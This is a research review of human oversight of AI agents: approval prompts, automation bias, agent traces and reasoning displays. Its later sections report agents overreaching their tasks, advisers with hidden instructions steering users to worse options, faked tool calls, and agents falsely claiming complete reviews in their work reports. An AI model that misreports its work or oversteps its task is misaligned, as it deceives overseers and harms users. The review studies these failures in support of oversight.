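People did much better in a preregistered experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). US residents from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the task required, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the actions the task required.

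The average hides a large difference between actions:

| Action outside the task | Participants who approved it |
| --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

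Many participants may have read the request to call the airport and decided it was a good idea. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, even if a user would have welcomed it. Excluding the phone call, participants blocked 68% of the overreach. But about a third approved permanently deleting a work file that nobody had asked the agent to delete, after spending an average of eight seconds on each prompt.

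Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers given a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests, so their catch rate was between those of the other two experiments.

| Experiment | Harmful share of prompts | Catch rate | False block rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |

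These results don't show that people outside the software industry are better reviewers than professional testers, because the conditions differed. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas coding agents usually show the command itself. They answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of these involved a questionable action, which constantly reminded them to look. Someone using a real agent may see hundreds of safe requests before a harmful one. Anthropic's setup is closer to that, though even one dangerous command per session is probably more than most users face.

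Asking to be consulted did not make people stricter either. Another group of Yan's participants first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and chose "ask me" for 81% of these rules. When the agent then asked them about overreach, they approved it 67% of the time. This figure covers only the actions they had to review under their own rules, so it is not directly comparable with the first group's 40%. Participants in every group still reported a strong sense of control.

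### Why attention fails

Even attentive users miss some dangerous actions because the prompt gives them too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. Technical users can often judge such a command, but other users typically cannot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

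Many users don't study permission requests. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about them, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Skimming can be a sensible way to use limited attention, as 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But skimming works only if the prompt makes the risky part easy to see. About a quarter focused on the command or title, which would not have helped with the setup script that looked routine but could run any code.

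Older research on consent dialogs suggests that people respond to the familiar look of a request before they consider its content. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed twelve variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users accepted more readily when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, apparently because years of clicking through those agreements had trained them to accept. Polite wording, and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. An agent's prompts resemble each other far more closely than those dialogs resembled licence agreements, and a user may answer dozens in an afternoon.

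Warnings can still work. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Users continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, and about a quarter of Chrome's. When warned of a possibly insecure connection, they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings and a third of Firefox's. One possible reason for this difference is that Firefox could remember an exception, while Chrome users might see the same warning for the same site repeatedly. Hossain and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

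Unlike most approval prompts, browser malware warnings appear in response to specific signs of danger. Agents that ask before every command interrupt the user mainly for safe ones. Hospitals have had the same problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and doses. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable because the alert did not matter for that patient. But correctly dismissing many alerts also gives doctors practice in dismissing the next one, which may matter.

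People can miss things they are looking for simply because those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for a target among cluttered objects on a screen, in a task meant to resemble baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half of the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner. Judging a command is a different task from spotting an object, so these percentages don't transfer to approval prompts. But people probably also miss a larger share of harmful requests when such requests are rare. If so, experiments in which a third or half of the requests are harmful will overstate the share that people catch in daily use.

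If people miss dangerous actions because they are rare and the prompts are repetitive, removing safe prompts should help. Yan's experiment gives a first hint that it may not always do so. In one group, a model allowed 8 of the required actions on its own and asked participants about the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. These participants approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% among those who had to answer all 18 prompts. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and overreach was already common in both groups. A more relevant test for real agents would start with hundreds of prompts and one or two harmful actions, then remove most of the safe prompts.

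## How far do people follow AI that is wrong, and do experts do better?

People who approve a dangerous command often haven't read it closely. But people also follow bad advice they have read, even when the evidence against it is in front of them. Psychologists began studying this in the 1990s, with computer aids for pilots.

### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flight task that included watching gauges and responding to certain readings. Some had a computer aid that told them when to respond and what to do. The aid was usually right, but the gauges were always right.

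The experiment distinguished two kinds of mistake. An *error of omission* is a failure to act because the aid gave no prompt. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. An *error of commission* is following a wrong recommendation. Students followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted them.

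Approval prompts can only help with errors of commission, where the agent proposes a wrong action. If an agent proposes paying the same invoice twice, the bookkeeper has a chance to refuse, but if it overlooks a missing credit note, no prompt appears and the bookkeeper has to think to check for the note.

Professional pilots made the same mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false message that an engine was on fire, although the other instruments showed that it was healthy. Every pilot who responded to the message shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, though the simulator had shown none.

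Some remedies helped a little. In later experiments by the same group, people who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Training about automation bias reduced only errors of commission, and two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

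### Wrong advice to doctors

More recent experiments have tested language models in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received sound advice on every case, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The group given errors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

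Some of that 28-point gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, because the comparison group received good advice. A group with no advice would have separated the two effects.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

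Members of the public follow bad advice on everyday decisions too. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people. Some consulted an AI adviser with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, such as a fitness tracker that locks the buyer into a subscription. This raised the odds of preferring a worse option five- to eightfold. A fivefold rise in the odds turns a 20% chance into a 56% chance. Most participants still called these advisers helpful. AI can either improve people's choice of investment fund or lead them to the worse one, according to an experiment with 3,700 people reported in *KI beeinflusst Auswahl von Aktienfonds*.

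### Do experts do better?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), more experienced radiologists were better at resisting bad advice, but they were still quite susceptible to it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms were for cancer, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
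| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested them only with a reliable system would have seen no benefit from experience. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

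Relying on software can hurt experts the most. An essay in The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the software. They may have taken an unmarked area as a sign that nothing was there, which is an error of omission. But six readers is a small group, and if the researchers picked them for their high scores without the software, some decline was likely even if the software had no effect.

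Experts have an advantage with agents because they can break a task into parts they know how to check. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals using the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often divided the problem up and examined the agent's output, so they finished less.

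### Experts also ignore good advice

Doctors who follow AI when it is wrong may still give it too little weight overall. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged each diagnosis against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On average, the radiologists' diagnoses improved when they saw the clinical history, but not when they saw the AI's predictions.

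The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. Their diagnoses improved when those predictions were highly confident and got worse when they were uncertain. The AI also improved diagnoses when radiologists were unsure and made them worse when radiologists were confident. Agarwal and colleagues traced these effects to two mistakes in how people combine evidence.

One is *automation neglect*, which means giving the AI's prediction too little weight relative to one's own information. (Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" for the opposite, giving it too much.) In the simplest case, a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks, and the radiologist and the AI have separate evidence. The radiologist should then combine the two like this:

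log(final odds) = log(own odds) + b × log(AI's odds)

The correct weight, b, is 1. Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI puts it at 90%, or 9 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 9 to 4, a 69% chance. A radiologist who gives the AI half the correct weight arrives at 3 to 4, or 43%, and decides the patient is probably healthy.

The other mistake is treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence when it comes partly from the same X-ray the radiologist read. Suppose the radiologist and the AI both put the chance of disease at 80% because of the same shadow. Multiplying the odds gives 94%, but the AI has added no new evidence, so the answer should stay at 80%. According to Agarwal and colleagues, automation neglect alone would still leave radiologists better off with AI than without it, but double counting can make them worse off. They conclude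 that, until people can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

Doctors may also discount information because it comes from AI. In an experiment with 372 Danish general practitioners, DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) found that an AI diagnosis of a urinary tract infection swayed doctors less than an equivalent rapid test did.

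### When is it reasonable to follow the AI?

When a person and an AI system disagree, the better choice depends on how often each is right. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the AI will be right in 79% of those cases. Without other information, the person should follow the AI every time they disagree. But if an experiment included only questions the AI got wrong, a person who did this would appear to over-rely on it completely.

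The answer changes when the person has good evidence about the particular case. If they have good reason to be 95% sure, the AI is right in only about a third of the cases where the two disagree. A doctor should reject the AI's diagnosis if a test result rules it out, however good the AI's overall record.

This makes the results of the experiment by Qazi and colleagues harder to interpret, because half the advice that one group received was wrong. A doctor used to a system that is right nine times in ten could have followed a policy that works well in practice and still scored badly. But this doesn't justify every case of following bad advice. In the flight experiment, the gauges were always right and the aid was not, so following the aid over the gauges was unjustified, however reliable the aid seemed.

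### Choices with no right answer

All of these experiments depend on a known right answer, but much professional work involves choosing between reasonable options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this by asking 50 analysts trained in estimating cause and effect to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service with Claude Code. The cooperative was deciding whether to expand the service or close it. Its board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not said how to measure productivity.

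Each analyst had to make four choices along the way, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), gives the share of analysts who went with the agent on each choice:

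| Choice | Options | Went with the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels adjusted for differences between farms | 82% |
| Farms to cover | Farms enrolled in the service, or all members | 81% |

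On average, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option that was, so without any influence from the agent the figure would have been about 50%, even if most analysts preferred the same option. If no analyst picked an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flips determined 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured.

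KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its view first on 77% of the choices, often probably before the analyst had formed one. But in the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference first, the analyst still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. According to 新智元, one analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent argued for changing two of its choices, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

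KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing an analysis to suit the results, so late registration weakens that protection. The delay matters little for the main finding, because the effect is so large and the measure so simple, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the closer results.

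### Smaller effects on the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the analysts' final recommendation. Another coin flip decided whether the agent favoured expansion or closure. Of the analysts whose agent favoured expansion, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% of those whose agent favoured closure. The researchers estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only one recommendation per analyst, compared with four analytical choices, the data are consistent with either no effect or a substantial one.

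The agent could also affect the recommendation through the earlier choices, each of which could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to take it past the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% excludes analysts who recommended a compromise, such as a one-year trial. So a manager who reviews only the last step could find that the recommendation follows from the estimate but miss how the agent shaped the estimate.

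### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts explained their choices without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. However, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Analysts who had gone with the agent on all four choices were about as confident in their recommendation as the others, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 73.

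The questionnaire asked people why they chose one option over the other, and "yield per hectare is easier to compare between farms" is a fair answer wherever the idea came from. People persuaded by a good argument naturally repeat it, so these answers don't show that the 85% were hiding or had forgotten the agent's part. But a manager who reads such an explanation can't tell whether the analyst weighed the alternatives or took the agent's view.

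Older research gives some reason to doubt what people say influenced them. The essay in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued homes after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they did students, but the students admitted this, while the agents mostly said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

### Fewer errors with AI

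Of another 11 analysts who did the same task without AI, six made serious errors in method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. A gap in errors that large is unlikely to be chance, but with so few people, the true error rate without AI could be from about 23% to 83%. According to 新智元, these 11 chose to work without AI. They may have been less skilled or less familiar with current tools, so the difference in errors may not be due to the agent.

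If it did, the result fits the rest of the trial. An agent can help an analyst avoid coding errors while also making most of the choices that have no right answer. A firm that banned agents to keep its analysts independent might therefore also get more mistakes in their work.

### Why independence matters

None of the options in this trial was wrong, so an analyst who always followed the agent made no error that would be counted in the four-outcome grid. But the value of a second opinion may be lost. Readers usually take a signature on a report to mean that a person has considered the alternatives. They have much less reason to believe this if the analyst would have signed the opposite analysis if chance had selected it instead.

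The loss grows when many people use the same agent. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent with no assigned preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Suppose two analysts working without the agent are equally likely to pick either option on each of the four choices. They have a 6% chance of matching on all four. If each picks the same agent's preferred option 86% of the time, the chance is 33%. Real analysts share training and habits, so they would match more often than 6% even without AI. Still, if both used the same agent, a board that commissioned a report from each would have less reason to be reassured by their agreement.

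Following the agent on such a choice is reasonable when either option would serve the client and nobody is counting on an independent view. Following it is harder to defend when the choice depends on what the client wants. For example, whether a farm that grows more at higher cost has become more productive is partly for the cooperative's board to decide, and an analyst who accepts the agent's answer without comment makes that decision for the board.

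The trial probably shows more influence than an ordinary agent would have, because hidden instructions told this one to argue for a side. It also used only one task, with synthetic data from a field that was new to the analysts. Nearly a third of them had no more than two years' experience in analysis, so some were arguably not experts. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial could have missed a moderate benefit from experience, because it had 50 people and most of them nearly always followed the agent.

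### Telling justified deference from bias

When a question has a right answer, researchers can ask people for their own answer, then show them advice that is sometimes wrong and see when they change their minds. Someone who accepts 95% of correct advice and 90% of wrong advice barely distinguishes between the two, while someone who accepts 95% and 40% is using judgement, despite still making mistakes. The advice should be wrong about as often as it is in real use, and people should know how often it has been right. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a sensible policy of following usually reliable advice for bias.

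Where no right answer exists, researchers can study why people follow an agent by varying the reasons it gives. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether analysts were persuaded or simply went along, since every agent argued its case. In a follow-up, some agents could state a preference without reasons, others could argue for one option, and others could make the strongest case for both. If a bare preference moved analysts as much as a full argument, the arguments could not explain the effect. If hearing both cases removed most of the preference's influence, the cause would be one-sided advice more than an unwillingness to think.

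In the existing trial, according to KIberblick, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the choices, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. Some analysts may have weighed the options silently, but an analyst who heard the case for only one option and did not ask about the other had little chance to be persuaded by comparing the two.

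## Does showing an agent's steps help users find its errors?

A record of what an agent clicked, read and entered gives users something to check besides the agent's argument for its result. But the record is sometimes false, and people often miss the errors it does reveal. A list of sensible steps can also make a wrong result more convincing.

### What a trace contains

Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft, works mainly in a web browser and can also run code and handle files. Its trace has five parts:

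- a plan, which the user can edit before the work starts
- a line of text for each action, such as opening a page or clicking a button
- a summary of each group of actions
- screenshots, which the user can open from the matching line of text
- a final answer, with a short account of how the agent reached it

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check this trace and whether other displays work better. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

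### Errors in a long trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, because people who use agents often do other things while they wait. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the results were:

| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save a list of every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
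| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

The aquarium task involved two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old visiting four times in a year. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

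These counts depend on the agent as well as on how well people read a trace. Some participants also noticed a flaw and accepted it. One got five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Still, nine of the 12 complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to understand, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

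### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* display explained the answer in a short text with links to supporting screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick for each one completed. It then listed the agent's assumptions, such as that someone asking about museum memberships did not want to bring guests. Participants judged whether finished results were correct, and could open the full trace at any time.

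| Display | Right judgments on wrong results | Right judgments on all results | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart did worst and the specification did best, but the percentages for wrong results rest on few judgments, with 9, 12 and 15 correct out of 23. Each display was used for a different set of three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. People also spent about a third longer with the specification, which could account for some of the errors they found.

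A separate study provides some support for listing assumptions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested aids that prompt people to think critically about an AI system's plan for a writing task. People whose aid focused on assumptions over-relied on the AI significantly less than people who used an aid called WhatIf. The effect was small, and no other difference in over-reliance between the aids was significant.

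### Faster checks, more confidence and no more errors caught

The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half of the results were wrong.

| Measure | Original | New | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
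| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per result | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when the user found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the user missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

*Hedges' g* is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary, with a small correction for sample size. People who found an error took 41 seconds less on average with the new interface. Their times typically varied by about 62 seconds, which gives an effect of about 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.85 means the average confidence rating with the new interface is higher than about 80% of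 the ratings with the old one.

The accuracy result is worse for the new interface than the 0.18 suggests. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each interface. The whole gain came from correct results, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the original interface and none with the new one. So the new interface helped participants find errors a little faster, but it did not help them find more errors.

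Their confidence also became a poorer guide to whether they were right. With the original interface, people who accepted a result rated their confidence at 5.0 on average when it was correct and 3.6 when it was wrong, and that doubt might lead a user to look again before acting. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8.

These findings rest on very few judgments. The confidence effect compares 11 missed errors with 11 others, and some came from the same people, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty. The interval for the 0.65 includes zero. Studies of this size can show that experienced users miss errors in these traces, and can suggest why, but they cannot give a reliable rate or rule out a modest improvement. A comparison of two separate groups would need nearly 500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18. A study in which everyone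 tries both interfaces would need fewer people, but still more than 12.

### Why a sensible process is weak evidence

When people in the second study accepted a wrong result, they most often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." In the aquarium task, a sensible process would be to look up the ticket prices, multiply by four visits, look up the price of the passes and subtract. The agent makes its error while carrying out this plan, when it cannot find one of the prices and makes one up.

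Reasonable-looking steps are good evidence that a result is right only if wrong results usually come from steps that look unreasonable. Suppose half of an agent's results are right, and its steps look reasonable for 95% of the right results and 90% of the wrong ones. Seeing reasonable steps then raises the chance that a result is right from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose the agent has to note any price it estimated, and such a note appears with 5% of right results and 60% of wrong ones. Seeing a note lowers the chance from 50% to 8%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a list of the agent's assumptions could be more useful than a flowchart of its steps.

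People also tend to check the easiest parts. Participants in the third study often confirmed the arithmetic, or that a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed an error elsewhere. In the aquarium task, the arithmetic can be correct even if one of the prices is a guess.

Hiding the process can also cause problems. With the specification, some participants could not tell how the pieces fitted together, and they went back to the full trace twice as often as with the flowchart. Knowing the process also helped some of them find errors, such as a criterion the agent had skipped.

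### Does written reasoning help people judge an answer?

Many AI systems also show the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people who cannot easily solve the problem themselves. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and half of the answers were wrong. Each type of display was shown to 25 participants, who earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

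| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Showing full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, although the paper's abstract says that reasoning traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are right. Only showing arguments for and against seemed to noticeably reduce acceptance of wrong answers, from 54% to 47%. That drop could be chance, since each percentage is based on about 100 judgments.

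Participants judged answers less accurately when they rated the full reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), by contrast, adding written reasoning made people significantly more likely to follow wrong AI suggestions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and gave both reasoning and highlighted text, tutors made the wrong decision 72% of the time and members of the public 84%. The effect may therefore depend on the task and on how well the reader can follow the reasoning. Neither experiment shows that reasoning reliably helps people reject wrong answers.

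### When an agent reports something it did not do

The pizza log was hard to read, and it also listed an item that never reached the cart. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people track down agents' errors. The most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action listed and the one carried out. In one travel task, the list included "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. A user who read only the list would have thought the booking was right.

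Screenshots and automatic logs of an agent's commands are usually better evidence than the agent's own description, because software other than the agent produces them, but even they can be unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites METR's investigation of an incident in which agents under evaluation hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

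Smyth and colleagues used automatic logs to check agents' final reports. They gave 12 AI models review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and recorded which files each agent opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line found only in that file. Even by that loose standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. When reporting on those incomplete reviews, agents falsely claimed a complete review 53% of the time and did not mention the gap another 28% of the time. About 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report.

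Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. But the researchers made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and several of the models already have successors. The figures show that the problem occurs across many models, but they do not measure how common it is in everyday use.

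Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. One overstated sentence is enough for a report to count, so this doesn't mean that 37% of the work was wrong. In a typical case, an agent told a user that its change would make sure certain database tables existed, but the user restarted the server and got the same error. The agent found only after the user objected that its code was discarding every command meant to create the tables.

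Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Resolving these cases took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which studied failures that users described in other settings, found 679 cases in which an agent misreported its own actions, 10.3% of the total.

A model can do much of the tedious work of comparing a report with the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in a report for supporting evidence in the log. It scored 93% on a measure that averages performance on truthful and untruthful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

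A summary based on the agent's account can make a false claim look more official. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave a requirement a green tick whenever the trace described it as complete, even if the agent had not done it. They did this on purpose because an automatic version could make the same mistake. They suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

### When the stated reasons leave something out

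Even if an agent describes its actions accurately, the reasons it gives may not be what determined its choice. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B but doesn't mention the hint, its explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research on this question. Tests on three models, including DeepSeek-R1, found that models trained to reason before answering were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but these tests used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Other work found that a model can appear faithful while omitting key factors, and that this varies sharply between families of models. Evidence also suggests that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text users see. This matters because OpenAI, Google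 and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the full reasoning, according to Palod and colleagues.

Readers are not good at noticing what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI system's moral judgment of a pictured scene and the reasoning behind it. They had planted an error in some of the explanations.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
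| --- | --- |
| No planted error | 16% |
| Missing step or premise | 39% |
| Invented detail | 66% |
| Contradiction | 69% |

Park and colleagues examined the unedited reasoning of six models, where omissions were also the most common flaw. Readers' trust mostly tracked their agreement with the verdict. A confident tone cut their odds of reporting an error by about 39% but hardly affected their trust. The verdicts were moral judgments, which have no answer to look up, so people may do better on factual tasks. But a user reviewing an agent's purchase has a similar difficulty, because an explanation of the chosen product's strengths may omit a cheaper alternative.

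Stated reasons can still expose a bad decision. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent tested on a page with a pre-ticked box for sharing personal information. The agent wrote that the box was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". A user who read this would know that the agent had seen the box and left it ticked. If the reasoning had not mentioned the box, that would not have meant the page was safe.

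### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Tang and colleagues also tested whether people protect themselves better when they supervise an agent. They built 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a confusing question about consent or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. Participants watched recordings of Operator, so letting the video play counted as approval and skipping ahead counted as refusal.

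Participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising, averaged across the 16 sites. The paper reports improvements in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show 10 improvements, four ties and two declines.

Some of that improvement probably came from the agent. Without supervision, Operator avoided the manipulation on 11 of the sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On those five, where the outcome depended most on the person, participants avoided the manipulation 54% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. Results varied greatly by site. Supervision raised avoidance from 33% to 80% for harmful default settings, but lowered it from 40% to 25% when a page misled users into creating an account. Each of these percentages comes from only about ten people.

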